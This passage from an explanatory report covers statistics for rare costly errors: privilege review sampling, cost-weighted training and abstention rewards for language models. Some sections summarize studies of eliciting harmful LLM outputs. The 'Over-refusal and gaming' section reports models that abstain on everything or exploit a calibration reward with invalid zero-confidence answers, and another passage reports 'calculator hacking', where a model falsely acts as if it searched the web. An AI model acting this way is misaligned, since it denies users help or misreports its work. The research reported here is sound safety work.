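Only privileged documents count as test cases for recall. Showing at least 95% recall, meaning that at most 5% of privileged documents are missed, takes at least 59 of them with none missed. If 1% of all documents are privileged, lawyers would have to read a random sample of about 5,900 to find that many.

A test that allows no failures is also hard to pass. A system with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would get through 30,000 cases without a failure only 5% of the time, and one with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would do so 74% of the time. A developer needs a system with an error rate well below the limit, or a larger test that allows a few failures.

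The usual formula for error bars doesn't help here because it estimates uncertainty from the variation in the results. When a system makes no mistakes, the error bars shrink to zero, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. In their simulations of tests with 100 questions, the formula's intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. They recommend the Wilson interval, which statisticians designed for proportions, or a Bayesian one. With no failures, a Bayesian calculation that initially treats all failure rates as equally likely gives almost the same limit as the rule of three.

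### What a sample of 50 could have shown Arena

In *McDermott*, Arena's lawyers requested a sample of 50 documents to check a production of about 22,000. Of the whole production, 24% turned out to be privileged. A competent reader of a random sample would have had a 0.76^50 chance, or about one in a million, of finding no privileged documents. This supports the judge's view that nobody did the check properly.

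The same sample would have been nearly useless for detecting a more ordinary error rate. Grossman, the expert witness, told the court that the privileged share is typically "well below one percent" when lawyers sample properly. If 1% of the documents were privileged, a competent reader would find none in a sample of 50 60% of the time. Even if the sample had contained no privileged documents, the production could still have contained about 1,300.

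Grossman's suggested sample of 2,400 would have been much better, but even finding no privileged documents in that sample would be consistent with a rate of 0.125%, or about 28 privileged documents among 22,000. That is a lower share than in any of the cases Subramanian cited, so a court might well consider the precaution reasonable, but that would do little for a client whose most damaging memo was one of the 28. To be 95% confident that no privileged documents remained, a lawyer would have to read 95% of the production.

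### Cheaper tests

Testers can save a lot of reading by adding rare cases to the test. Lawyers could collect 300 documents they already know to be privileged, perhaps from the log of an earlier case, and measure recall on those. But they must reweight the results before using them to predict precision. Suppose a test set has 500 privileged and 500 harmless documents, and a system catches 475 of the privileged ones and wrongly flags 5 of the harmless ones, for a precision of 99%. In the set of 100,000, the same rates would produce 950 correct flags and 990 false alarms, for a precision of 49%.

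This method assumes that the known privileged documents resemble the unknown ones. The known ones may be easier to detect, because somebody has already found them. If nobody recognised a small law firm's emails as privileged last time, the test set won't contain any of them.

Another option is stratified sampling, which divides the documents into groups and samples some groups more heavily. If a system scores each document, the most useful place to look for misses is usually just below the threshold. Reviewer A passes 98,100 documents, including 50 privileged ones. Suppose A is such a system, and 40 of its misses are among the 3,000 documents that scored just below the threshold. A random sample of 1,000 passed documents would probably contain at most one privileged document. If lawyers instead read a random 1,000 of the 3,000 near the threshold, they would find about 13. Because they read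 a third of that group, they would estimate that it contains about 40.

If lawyers read 1,000 of the other 95,100 documents and find nothing privileged, the rule of three still allows up to about 285 misses among the 95,100. Stratified sampling gives a valid estimate as long as the lawyers sample every group and weight the results correctly. But it saves work only if the system's scores help distinguish privileged documents from the rest, and privileged documents that the system confidently scores as harmless are still as hard to find as before.

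### Making a language model fail more often

Researchers have applied the same idea to language models. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that a one-in-a-billion failure could occur many times if more than a billion people run AI agents continuously. By the rule of three, a tester would need about three billion clean runs to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion.

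Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tested three small models on school maths problems, using about 100,000 versions of each problem with different names and numbers. The failures were heavily concentrated in certain values. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. The researchers used an algorithm that learns which values cause failures and samples them more often. To correct for this, they weighted each failure by how likely that version was under ordinary sampling, divided by how likely it was under the new sampling. In the best case, this method matched the precision of random sampling with 1/156 as many runs. It also measured failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061% for two models that were both over 99.9% accurate on the same problem.

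The weights are correct only if the new sampling could select every version that can fail, so Kim and colleagues mixed in some ordinary sampling. A more practical limit is that the algorithm needs examples of failures to learn where they occur. They left out combinations of model and problem in which failures were too rare to find, though a tester would most want to measure those.

Failures can also come from the randomness in a model's answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

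To avoid generating so many answers, they altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The altered model must be able to produce every harmful answer the original can, and the tester needs access to the model's internals. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids altering the model by spending more of the sampling budget on partly written answers that seem likely to end in a failure.

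These methods measure the risk of particular requests, and that risk may not carry over to similar ones. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

### Stress tests

A stress test, which searches for inputs that make a system fail, is the quickest way to find a weakness. But Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that it can't show how often the failure will occur, because the tester chose inputs that tend to cause it.

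Stress tests can be poor predictors of error rates in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's data to compare two ways of predicting whether each kind of forbidden content would become more or less common with a new GPT-5 model. One used challenging prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other had the new model write the next reply in real conversations with the previous model. In the 13 comparisons where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the first method predicted the right direction 7 times, about as often as a coin toss would, and the second did so 12 times.

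Eshra and colleagues try to search for failures and estimate their probability at the same time. They generate prompts at random from a fixed distribution, keep those with the worst responses, look for similar prompts with even worse responses, and repeat. If one in ten prompts reaches the first level of severity, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, a failure at the fourth level has a probability of one in 10,000. The method needed as few as 200 runs to estimate how often models produced extremely long or repetitive answers. But the probability applies only to the researchers' artificial prompts, and they say it should not be read as an estimate of how often real users will see the failure.

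### Forecasting from near misses

A tester who has seen no failures may still have seen near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic, used near misses to forecast failures in a much larger set of queries. For each test query, the researchers measured the probability that the model would produce a harmful output, even if it usually refused. They then tracked how the highest probability grew with the number of queries.

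Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 0.1% chance of producing harmful instructions, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1% chance. As powers of ten, these are 10^−3 and 10^−2, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. Jones and colleagues found that the exponent tends to keep shrinking by the same fraction with each tenfold increase in queries. The next exponents would be about −1.33 and −0.89, which puts the worst of 10,000 queries at about 5% and the worst of 100,000 at about 13%. In practice, they convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of queries.

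They tested this on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, mostly measuring the probability of one specific harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their forecasts of the worst query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

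Even with a tenfold margin of error, the forecast is more useful than a clean test that gives no warning. It assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which won't be true if attackers learn from their attempts. It also assumes that the trend continues beyond the range the researchers checked, which was at most 1,000 times the size of the test. Because the line depends on only ten queries, an unlucky selection can change it a lot. The method also can't anticipate a failure that the test queries show no trace of.

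### When 64 cases are worth six

The rule of three assumes independent cases, and tests often contain many versions of the same one. The 64 emergency responses in the ChatGPT Health study, for example, came from only four vignettes. The survey statistician Leslie Kish developed a correction for this, which *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing the cultural values of language models, applies to repeated questions:

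design effect = 1 + *ρ* × (*m* − 1)

Here *m* is the number of variants of each case, and *ρ* measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent cases. ChatGPT Health missed 13, 15, 5 and 0 of the 16 variants of the four vignettes, which implies a *ρ* of about 0.6 and a design effect of about 10. The 64 responses were therefore equivalent to about six independent cases. Even if all 64 had been correct, the test could have shown only that the miss rate was below about 39%, whereas the rule of three, applied to all 64 responses, would have given a limit of about 5%.

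Larger tests have the same problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) looked at DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the margin of error three times as wide, so the test was only as informative as about 1,000 independent questions. Similarly, asking a model the same question repeatedly measures its performance on that question more precisely but adds no new questions.

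### When the answer key is wrong

Suppose a system fails in 0.1% of cases, and 1% of the reference labels in a test of 10,000 cases are wrong. The system makes 10 real errors, but about 100 of its correct answers also count as errors because their labels are wrong. Its measured failure rate is therefore about 1.1%, 11 times the true rate. On the same test, a perfect system would have a measured failure rate of 1%, and a system that failed in 0.2% of cases would have one of about 1.2%.

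In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found label errors throughout popular tests of language models. They corrected or removed questions in fifteen of them and found that leading models still failed some simple questions, including school maths problems. The label errors had hidden these failures, because anyone who saw a few wrong answers could blame the answer key.

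An expert can fix much of this by rechecking only the 110 apparent errors. This doesn't help when the system and the label are wrong in the same way, such as when both classify a privileged email as ordinary business advice. The test then counts a miss as a correct answer, and nobody has a reason to look at it again. Such errors may be common, because the software may well misclassify the same documents that a lawyer does.

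Experts may not agree on the right label either. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a physician re-review 15 disputed triage answers, the physician's choice fell within the range of accepted answers for only 6. In a privilege check, the person reading the sample can also miss documents. If that reader catches only 75% of the privileged ones, as one senior lawyer did when measured against another, Arena's production could still contain about 37 privileged documents after a clean sample of 2,400, instead of 28.

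### When real use differs from the test

A test measures the failure rate only for the kinds of cases it contains. A new client, a new law firm or a new type of attack can suddenly change that rate, no matter how many cases passed last year.

The test may also differ from real use in ways that testers don't notice. Williams and colleagues predicted that 1.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies would involve "calculator hacking", which means using a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The conversations were realistic, but the test software differed from the software that ran ChatGPT. Without such differences, the largest prediction error in any of the 20 categories would have been about 2.5-fold.

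Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. But they were better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and those are the changes a developer most needs to know about in advance.

### When failures come together

A single fault can cause many misses, as Arena's search instruction did. Suppose one system misses about 10 privileged documents in every lawsuit with 100,000 documents. Another misses none in 99 out of 100 such lawsuits, but in the other one it fails to recognise the client's lawyers and misses all 1,000 privileged documents. Both systems miss about 10 documents per lawsuit on average.

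A test on 30,000 documents from one lawsuit would probably reveal nothing wrong with the second system, because those documents count as only one independent case. To show that such a collapse happens in fewer than 1% of lawsuits, a tester would need 299 lawsuits without one. Few law firms could run that test, but a firm can check a sample of documents in every new lawsuit, which works well for detecting a large failure. If 1% of the documents the system passed were privileged, a competent reader who checked 300 of them would find at least one privileged document about 95% of the time.

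### Monitoring after release

No test before release can cover everything, so developers and users also have to look for errors afterwards. People usually notice false alarms because someone complains about a refused payment or a blocked message. A miss looks like a harmless item until the damage appears, and even then the victim may not connect the damage with the decision. A patient whom a chatbot wrongly told to wait may go to a hospital that never hears about the chatbot. An opponent in a lawsuit who receives a privileged document may not realise it is privileged.

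Arena's mistake went unnoticed for about 14 months, and for each privileged document that led to its discovery, Arena had disclosed about 600.

Reports of errors are therefore a poor basis for estimating a rate. Drug regulators face the same difficulty when a side effect appears only after a drug is on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, under regulatory guidance, companies should not calculate such a side effect's frequency from voluntary reports and should instead apply the rule of three to the trials in which it did not occur. If 3,000 patients took the drug in those trials, the company would assume a frequency of up to 1 in 1,000. This can overestimate the frequency, but counting only the reported cases could greatly underestimate it.

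The alternative is to keep checking random samples, as in an elusion test, whether or not anyone has complained. After releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI used automated checks on about 700,000 samples of real use to look for new kinds of misbehaviour, and found none. By the rule of three, a sample this large could rule out a rate above about 0.0004% for one particular failure. Williams and colleagues claimed a weaker limit of 0.003%, because they assumed that their checks would reliably recognise a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new behaviours. They also acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million.

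Most organisations can check far fewer items. A law firm whose lawyers read 100 documents a day, chosen at random from those the model passed, would need 300 days to check 30,000. If the vendor updated the model during that time, the firm might have to start counting again.

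## How should training weight the costly error?

Training can change how often a system makes the costly error. It adjusts a classifier to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far the classifier's outputs are from the right answers. Ordinary training counts every document equally. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, one option is to multiply the loss on each privileged document by 99. But if the model already gives accurate probabilities, lowering the threshold for flagging a document has the same effect without retraining.

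### Why a weight is equivalent to a threshold

Most classifiers train on log loss. If the model gives a document probability *q* of being privileged, its loss is −ln *q* when the document is privileged and −ln(1 − *q*) when it is harmless. Suppose a developer multiplies the loss on privileged documents by *w*. For documents whose true probability of being privileged is *p*, the average loss is then

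−*w* × *p* × ln *q* − (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *q*)

This is smallest when

*q* = *wp* ÷ (*wp* + 1 − *p*)

With a weight of 99, a document with a true probability of 1% gets an output of 50%, and one with a true probability of 10% gets 92%. The output is above 50% exactly when *p* is above 1/(1 + *w*), which is the threshold for a cost ratio of *w*. This weighted model with a threshold of 50% therefore flags the same documents as an unweighted model with a threshold of 1%.

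Anyone who knows the weight *w* can convert the model's output *q* back to the true probability *p*, using *p* = *q* ÷ (*q* + *w* × (1 − *q*)). A developer who forgets to do this can count the cost twice. For example, a developer who trains with a weight of 99 and then also sets the threshold at 1% will withhold every document with more than about a 1 in 9,800 chance of being privileged.

Resampling has a similar effect. A developer can include 99 copies of each privileged document, or keep only one in 99 of the harmless ones, although discarding documents wastes information. SMOTE, a popular alternative, creates artificial examples between a rare example and one of its nearest rare neighbours. People often resample until the two classes are the same size, which amounts to a weight of 99 when 1,000 of 100,000 documents are privileged. Feng and colleagues mention setting the costs from the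 class sizes in this way when the real costs are unknown. Like balanced accuracy, this approach doesn't account for how much harm a disclosure does.

### What rebalancing does to the probabilities

In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tested the effects of balancing classes using data on 3,369 premenopausal women with tumours in or near the ovaries, 20% of which were malignant. With a threshold of 50%, models trained on the original data caught about 30% of the cancers. Balancing the classes raised this to around 70%, but so did keeping the original models and lowering the threshold to 19%. The AUC was about 0.8 in every case.

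The formula above predicts that balancing the classes will make the estimated odds of cancer 4.2 times too high, because the training data contained 4.2 benign tumours for each cancer. The researchers measured errors that correspond to odds 3.7 to 4.5 times too high. A woman with a 20% risk would typically get an estimate of about 50%. If doctors had operated on everyone whose estimated risk was above a threshold of 30% or more, using the balanced models would have been worse than operating on nobody.

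*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. The researchers compared the original data with three ways of balancing it. The median AUC fell by 0.01 or less, while the median Brier score, for which lower is better, rose by 0.03 to 0.08. One model for undiagnosed diabetes kept its AUC of 0.83 after the researchers discarded most of the healthy people from its training data, but its Brier score rose from 0.027 to 0.184. The clearest exception was a model predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, whose AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91. The researchers tested only full balancing, and a milder correction might do less harm.

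Researchers disagree about how well developers can repair the probabilities after resampling. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), discarding common examples did the most damage. On a dataset with 70 common examples for each rare one, discarding them raised the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies from 0.008 to 0.395. Recalibrating the models reduced such gaps by up to 66%. A formula for undoing the change in class sizes worked after discarding examples but not after SMOTE, because SMOTE's artificial examples also change what the rare class looks like. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) cites simulations in which recalibration did not always repair the damage. Training on the original data is safer if the probabilities matter.

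### When weighting still helps

Lowering the threshold works only if the model ranks the documents well. A very simple model may not be able to learn every distinction, and a weight can change which ones it learns.

In this invented example, a model can use only one rule to flag privileged documents. It could flag the 800 documents that contain a law firm's email domain, 700 of which are privileged. Or it could flag the 5,000 that contain any lawyer's name, 980 of which are privileged.

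| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Total errors | Total cost if a miss is 99 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm's domain | 300 | 100 | 400 | 29,800 |
| Any lawyer's name | 20 | 4,020 | 4,040 | 6,000 |

Unweighted training would produce the first rule, because that rule makes fewer errors. The other 99,200 documents would then all have the same score, about 0.3%, so no threshold could separate out the ones that mention a lawyer. Training with a weight of 99 would produce the second rule and cut the cost by about 80%.

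Results on real data fit this explanation. Intharah and colleagues describe a benchmark of 104 datasets in which SMOTE raised the average AUC of simple decision trees from 0.812 to 0.881. In their own tests of random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many trees, SMOTE did not reliably change AUC. Tuning the threshold without resampling also gave these stronger models a better balance between recall and the share of harmless items correctly passed than SMOTE did.

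Resampling can also make training more practical when privileged documents are rare. A neural network usually learns from small batches, and with a base rate of 1%, a random batch of 32 documents contains no privileged ones 72% of the time. Showing privileged documents more often can make training more stable, and the developer can later correct the model's probabilities for the resampling. But if the training set contains only 20 privileged emails, repeating them adds no information about kinds of privileged email that aren't among those 20.

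### Weights that fade in large networks

A large network can often fit every example in its training data, so it doesn't have to accept one kind of error to avoid the other. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish photographs of cats and dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. The weights strongly affected the networks early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the share of new images that a network classified as dogs was not clearly related to the weights.

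Their explanation comes from the theory of simpler networks. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep reducing its loss by making its outputs more extreme. The boundary between the classes then depends increasingly on where the closest examples lie, and weighting those examples doesn't change their positions. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account of the effect.

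The effect of the weights doesn't always fade in practice. Byrd and Lipton tested BERT, an early language model, and the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle. Developers usually trained BERT on a new task for only three or four passes, so weights would still have mattered. Penalising large network parameters restored some of the effect, but the strength of the weighting then depended on the size of that penalty, which is unrelated to the error costs. Removing examples of one class still changed the results after long training.

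One remedy is logit adjustment. A logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), and weighting by *w* should add ln *w* to it, or about 4.6 for a weight of 99. The developer can add this amount after training, which is another way of moving the threshold. Alternatively, the training software can subtract 4.6 from every score before calculating the loss, and the developer then uses the model without the subtraction. This pushes the network to separate privileged documents from harmless ones by a wider margin. The effect of this fixed shift could also fade if the network's scores keep growing, so adjusting after training is more dependable. The developer should first calibrate the network on documents it has not seen, because a network that fits all its training data is often overconfident.

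Constrained training starts with a cap on the costly error. The software raises the weight on misses while the model exceeds the cap and lowers it when the model is below the cap. Suppose a developer wants at most 1% misses and 10% false alarms. *Of Dice and Games* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2024) proves that if, for every way of weighting the two errors, some learner's weighted error is no higher than the same weighted average of 1% and 10%, an algorithm can combine these learners into one that meets both caps. A large network may make no misses on its training documents, so the software must measure misses on other documents.

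### Confidence targets for language models

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the attempts that earned higher rewards more likely. A common reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess never scores worse than "I don't know". In *TruthRL* (2025), this reward quickly reduced abstention (declining to answer) to nearly zero.

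In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that tests encourage the same behaviour. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

At *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 by answering, so it should abstain. A model that is 95% sure would average 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so it should answer. This is equivalent to the threshold rule for privilege, and a confidence target of 99% corresponds to a cost ratio of 99.

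Kalai and colleagues want the target stated in the instructions because the right penalty depends on the user and the task. Without a stated penalty, a cautious model can be best for some users and a bold model for others. Stating the penalty could in principle let one model do well at every target.

Models may ignore the target. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and gave wrong answers more than 10% of the time, even when abstaining on every question would have scored better. These models are more than a year old, so newer ones may respond better. The wording of the prompt can also affect abstention more than the stakes do. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a study in which an explicit "I don't know" instruction sharply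 reduced the share of questions that Llama-3-8B answered.

### Rewarding a model for abstaining

Mohamadi and colleagues then trained small models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −*λ* for a wrong answer. They first used logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. With no penalty, the model answered about 15% of the puzzles wrongly and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell below 2%. These models learned to abstain selectively, on roughly 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones.

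They repeated the experiment on difficult school maths problems with a larger model. The last two columns below show the same results under two different penalties.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score per 100 questions if an error costs 1 | Score per 100 questions if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 81 | 25 |
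| 10 | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers and reduced correct answers by only one percentage point. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 reduced wrong answers by another 3.5 points, but it also reduced correct answers by about 25 points. The higher penalty is better only if a wrong answer does more than about seven times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

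Another approach rewards a model for stating its confidence accurately. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the model gives an answer and a confidence *q*. The reward is 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the answer is correct and −*q*² if it is wrong. The model earns the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct and reporting its true chance of being right. The user then decides how much confidence to require.

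### Over-refusal and gaming

In the logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 made the model abstain on everything. It gave no wrong answers but became useless, like a reviewer who withholds all 100,000 documents. Even with a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles for a while before it recovered.

*KARL* (2026) explains why some models don't recover once they refuse every question. A common training method has the model answer each question several times and compares the rewards within that group. When a group contains only wrong answers and refusals, the refusals always earn higher rewards. Once the model refuses every time, all the rewards in the group are equal, so the method has no difference to learn from and training stops improving the model.

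The outcome can depend on whether the model improves enough before the penalty for wrong answers makes it stop answering. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) began with a model that was right 70% of the time when it answered, so answering and abstaining broke even at a penalty of 2.34. With a penalty 25% higher, the model still answered 94% of the questions after training, because its accuracy soon rose above the 75% needed to break even. With a penalty four times the original break-even level, it needed 90% accuracy but reached only 77–80%, and it stopped answering within 80 training steps.

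Developers can try to prevent excessive abstention by changing the rewards as the model learns. The method in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) gives a smaller reward for abstaining on questions that the model could probably answer, and adjusts the reward when the model abstains too much or too little overall. Developers should also track the number of correct answers, because accuracy on the answered questions alone can't reveal a model that meets its accuracy target by abstaining on everything.

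A model can also exploit a badly chosen calibration reward. When *Beyond Binary Rewards* tested a reward based on the logarithm of the stated confidence, the model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. Its calibration was nearly perfect, but its accuracy was 0%, compared with 34.4% under the squared-error reward.

The arithmetic shows why this happened. Suppose the model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states that confidence honestly. With the logarithmic reward, the guess scores 0.3 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.7 × ln 0.7, or about −0.31 on average. An answer that is certain to be wrong scores higher, at 0, if the model gives it with zero confidence. With the squared-error reward, that answer still scores 0 but the honest guess averages 0.09, so guessing is better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the difference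 to the logarithmic penalty having no limit, unlike the squared-error penalty.

Users can also undo the training by asking again until the model answers. Mohamadi and colleagues let the model trained with a penalty of 1 try each logic puzzle up to 64 times, stopping at its first answer. Correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and wrong ones from about 3% to 7%. Asking again therefore helped only if a wrong answer did less than about four times as much harm as a correct answer did good.

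### One model for each cost ratio, or one threshold for each user

A penalty fixed in training suits only users whose error costs are similar to it. On the logic puzzles, the model trained without a penalty scored 0.84 per question when errors cost nothing and −2.36 when an error cost 20. The model trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.56 when an error cost 20. A company could train a separate model for each cost ratio, but it would have to train and test another whenever a client's costs fell outside the range its models covered.

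Training one model to adjust to a penalty stated in its instructions has proved difficult. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varied the confidence target at random during training, and the model refused at about the same rate whatever the target. Mohamadi and colleagues had slightly more success on the maths problems. Raising the stated penalty from 0 to 10 changed their single model's abstention rate by 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models.

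*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to how the training software compares answers in a group. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the spread of rewards in the group. If half the answers are right and half are wrong, their adjusted rewards are +1 and −1 whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9, so the model can't learn from the size of the penalty. The researchers removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards for high confidence targets, whose large penalties would otherwise dominate the training.

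When the target rose from 10% to 90%, their single model's average abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of 90%. The problem was worst on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of obscure facts, where even a larger version of the model could answer only 8% of the questions correctly when it had to answer them all. Averaged over ten targets from 0 to 90%, its accuracy there was 37 percentage points below the target. Pooling the questions from all eight tests concealed this failure, because the average shortfall was then only 0.1 points.

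He and colleagues compared this approach with training for stated confidence and applying a threshold afterwards. They scored each model on both correct and wrong answers across the ten targets. The threshold did better with a small model (0.235 against 0.214), while following the target did better with a larger one (0.261 against 0.236). Mohamadi and colleagues found that separately trained models beat a confidence threshold when errors were costly. So neither approach is clearly better for language models.

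For a task like privilege review, calibrating the model and setting a threshold is still the best place to start. The cost ratio can change between cases, for example when a court approves a clawback order, and a lawyer can change the threshold without retraining the model. Separate training makes more sense when one organisation faces the same costs in very many cases.

None of these experiments comes close to the cost ratios in privilege review. He and colleagues trained with targets up to 90%, equivalent to a penalty of 9. At a cost ratio of 280, the model would have to be 99.6% sure that a document is harmless before handing it over. The confidence-trained model they tested reported its confidence only in steps of 10 percentage points, so it had no setting between 90% and 100%. Checking such a high threshold also takes a lot of data. By the rule of three, to confirm that fewer than 0.36%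 of documents scored near the threshold are privileged, lawyers would need to review about 840 of them and find none privileged.

### Keeping the threshold and the final test separate

A threshold chosen because it worked well on a set of documents will probably look better on that set than on new ones. Developers therefore need at least three separate sets:

1. A training set, which teaches the model to recognise privileged documents.
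2. A validation set, which the developer uses to calibrate the model, choose its settings and set the threshold.
3. A final test set, which the developer uses once, after fixing everything else.

With 1,000 known privileged documents, a developer might put 600 in the training set and 200 each in the validation and final test sets. If the model is well calibrated, the developer can calculate the threshold directly from the cost ratio and needs the validation set mainly for calibration. When privileged documents are scarce, the developer can divide the training and validation documents into several parts and use each part in turn as the validation set, leaving the final test set untouched.

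Many researchers don't keep tuning data separate from evaluation data. Intharah and colleagues examined 71 studies of methods for rare classes and found that in 35 of them, the researchers chose settings using results on the evaluation data. In only nine had they clearly kept tuning separate. This biases results toward whichever method gets the most attempts. In one study, the researchers compared the best of 294 versions of their own method with the best of two versions of its rival.

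Resampling before splitting the data is even more misleading, because copies of a test example, or artificial examples based on it, can end up in the training set. *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics* demonstrated this using random data with nothing to learn. When the researchers applied SMOTE after splitting the data, the models had an AUC of about 0.5, which is chance level, but when they applied it before, the models appeared to predict the random labels much better. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of applications of SMOTE contain this mistake. They also cite more than 20 studies of premature birth whose nearly perfect results dropped sharply when other researchers split the data first.

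Legal documents add a similar risk, because the same email can appear in dozens of mailboxes and in every reply to it. The developer should keep all copies of a document and the whole email chain in the same set. If the model will work on new lawsuits, it is better to keep each lawsuit entirely within one set. The validation and test sets should also have the real base rate or be reweighted to match it, because a model calibrated on a balanced set will overstate the risk in a real collection.

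If the developer changes the threshold because of a poor result on the final test, the test documents become part of the validation set, and the next test needs new documents.

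## When should a model pass a case to a person?

Software that reviews documents can release a document, withhold it or refer it to a lawyer. Training a model to abstain makes referral possible, but it does not determine when a lawyer's time is worth paying for. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives the best balance between a system's errors and the cases it declines to decide. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes a version of the rule that uses costs, in which the system should decline whenever the expected cost of its best guess is higher than the cost of declining.

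### Release, withhold or refer

Suppose a miss costs 100, a false alarm costs 1 and a lawyer's review costs 0.2. If the lawyer is always right and a document has probability *p* of being privileged, the average costs are:

- release: 100*p*
- withhold: 1 − *p*
- refer: 0.2

Referring costs less than releasing when *p* is above 0.2%, and less than withholding when *p* is below 80%. The lawyer should therefore read every document with *p* between those two values. Without a lawyer, the software would release documents with *p* below about 1% and withhold the rest.

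A review saves the most at about 1%, where the software's best guess costs 0.99 on average. At 50%, withholding costs only 0.5 on average. So when a miss costs far more than a false alarm, sending lawyers the documents closest to 50%, where the software is least sure, is a poor use of their time. A review also can't save more than the cost of a false alarm, which is 1, because the software can always withhold the document instead. A review that costs 1 or more is therefore never worthwhile, however bad a miss is.

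Real lawyers make mistakes. If the lawyer misses one privileged document in five but never raises a false alarm, referring costs 0.2 + 20*p*, and the range in which referring is best shrinks to about 0.25% to 3.8%. Above 3.8%, withholding has a lower expected cost. At 50%, for example, referring costs 10.2 on average, because the lawyer would release a tenth of such documents by mistake. A miss rate of one in five is not especially pessimistic, since one of Vinjumur's senior lawyers missed a quarter of the documents that the other considered privileged.

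Suppose the software gives 92,000 of the collection's 100,000 documents a 0.05% chance of being privileged, 7,000 a 2% chance and 1,000 an 81.4% chance. If these probabilities are right, the three groups contain 46, 140 and 814 privileged documents.

| Policy | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Release the 92,000, withhold the rest | 11,646 |
| Release the 92,000, refer the 7,000 to a perfect lawyer, withhold the 1,000 | 6,186 |
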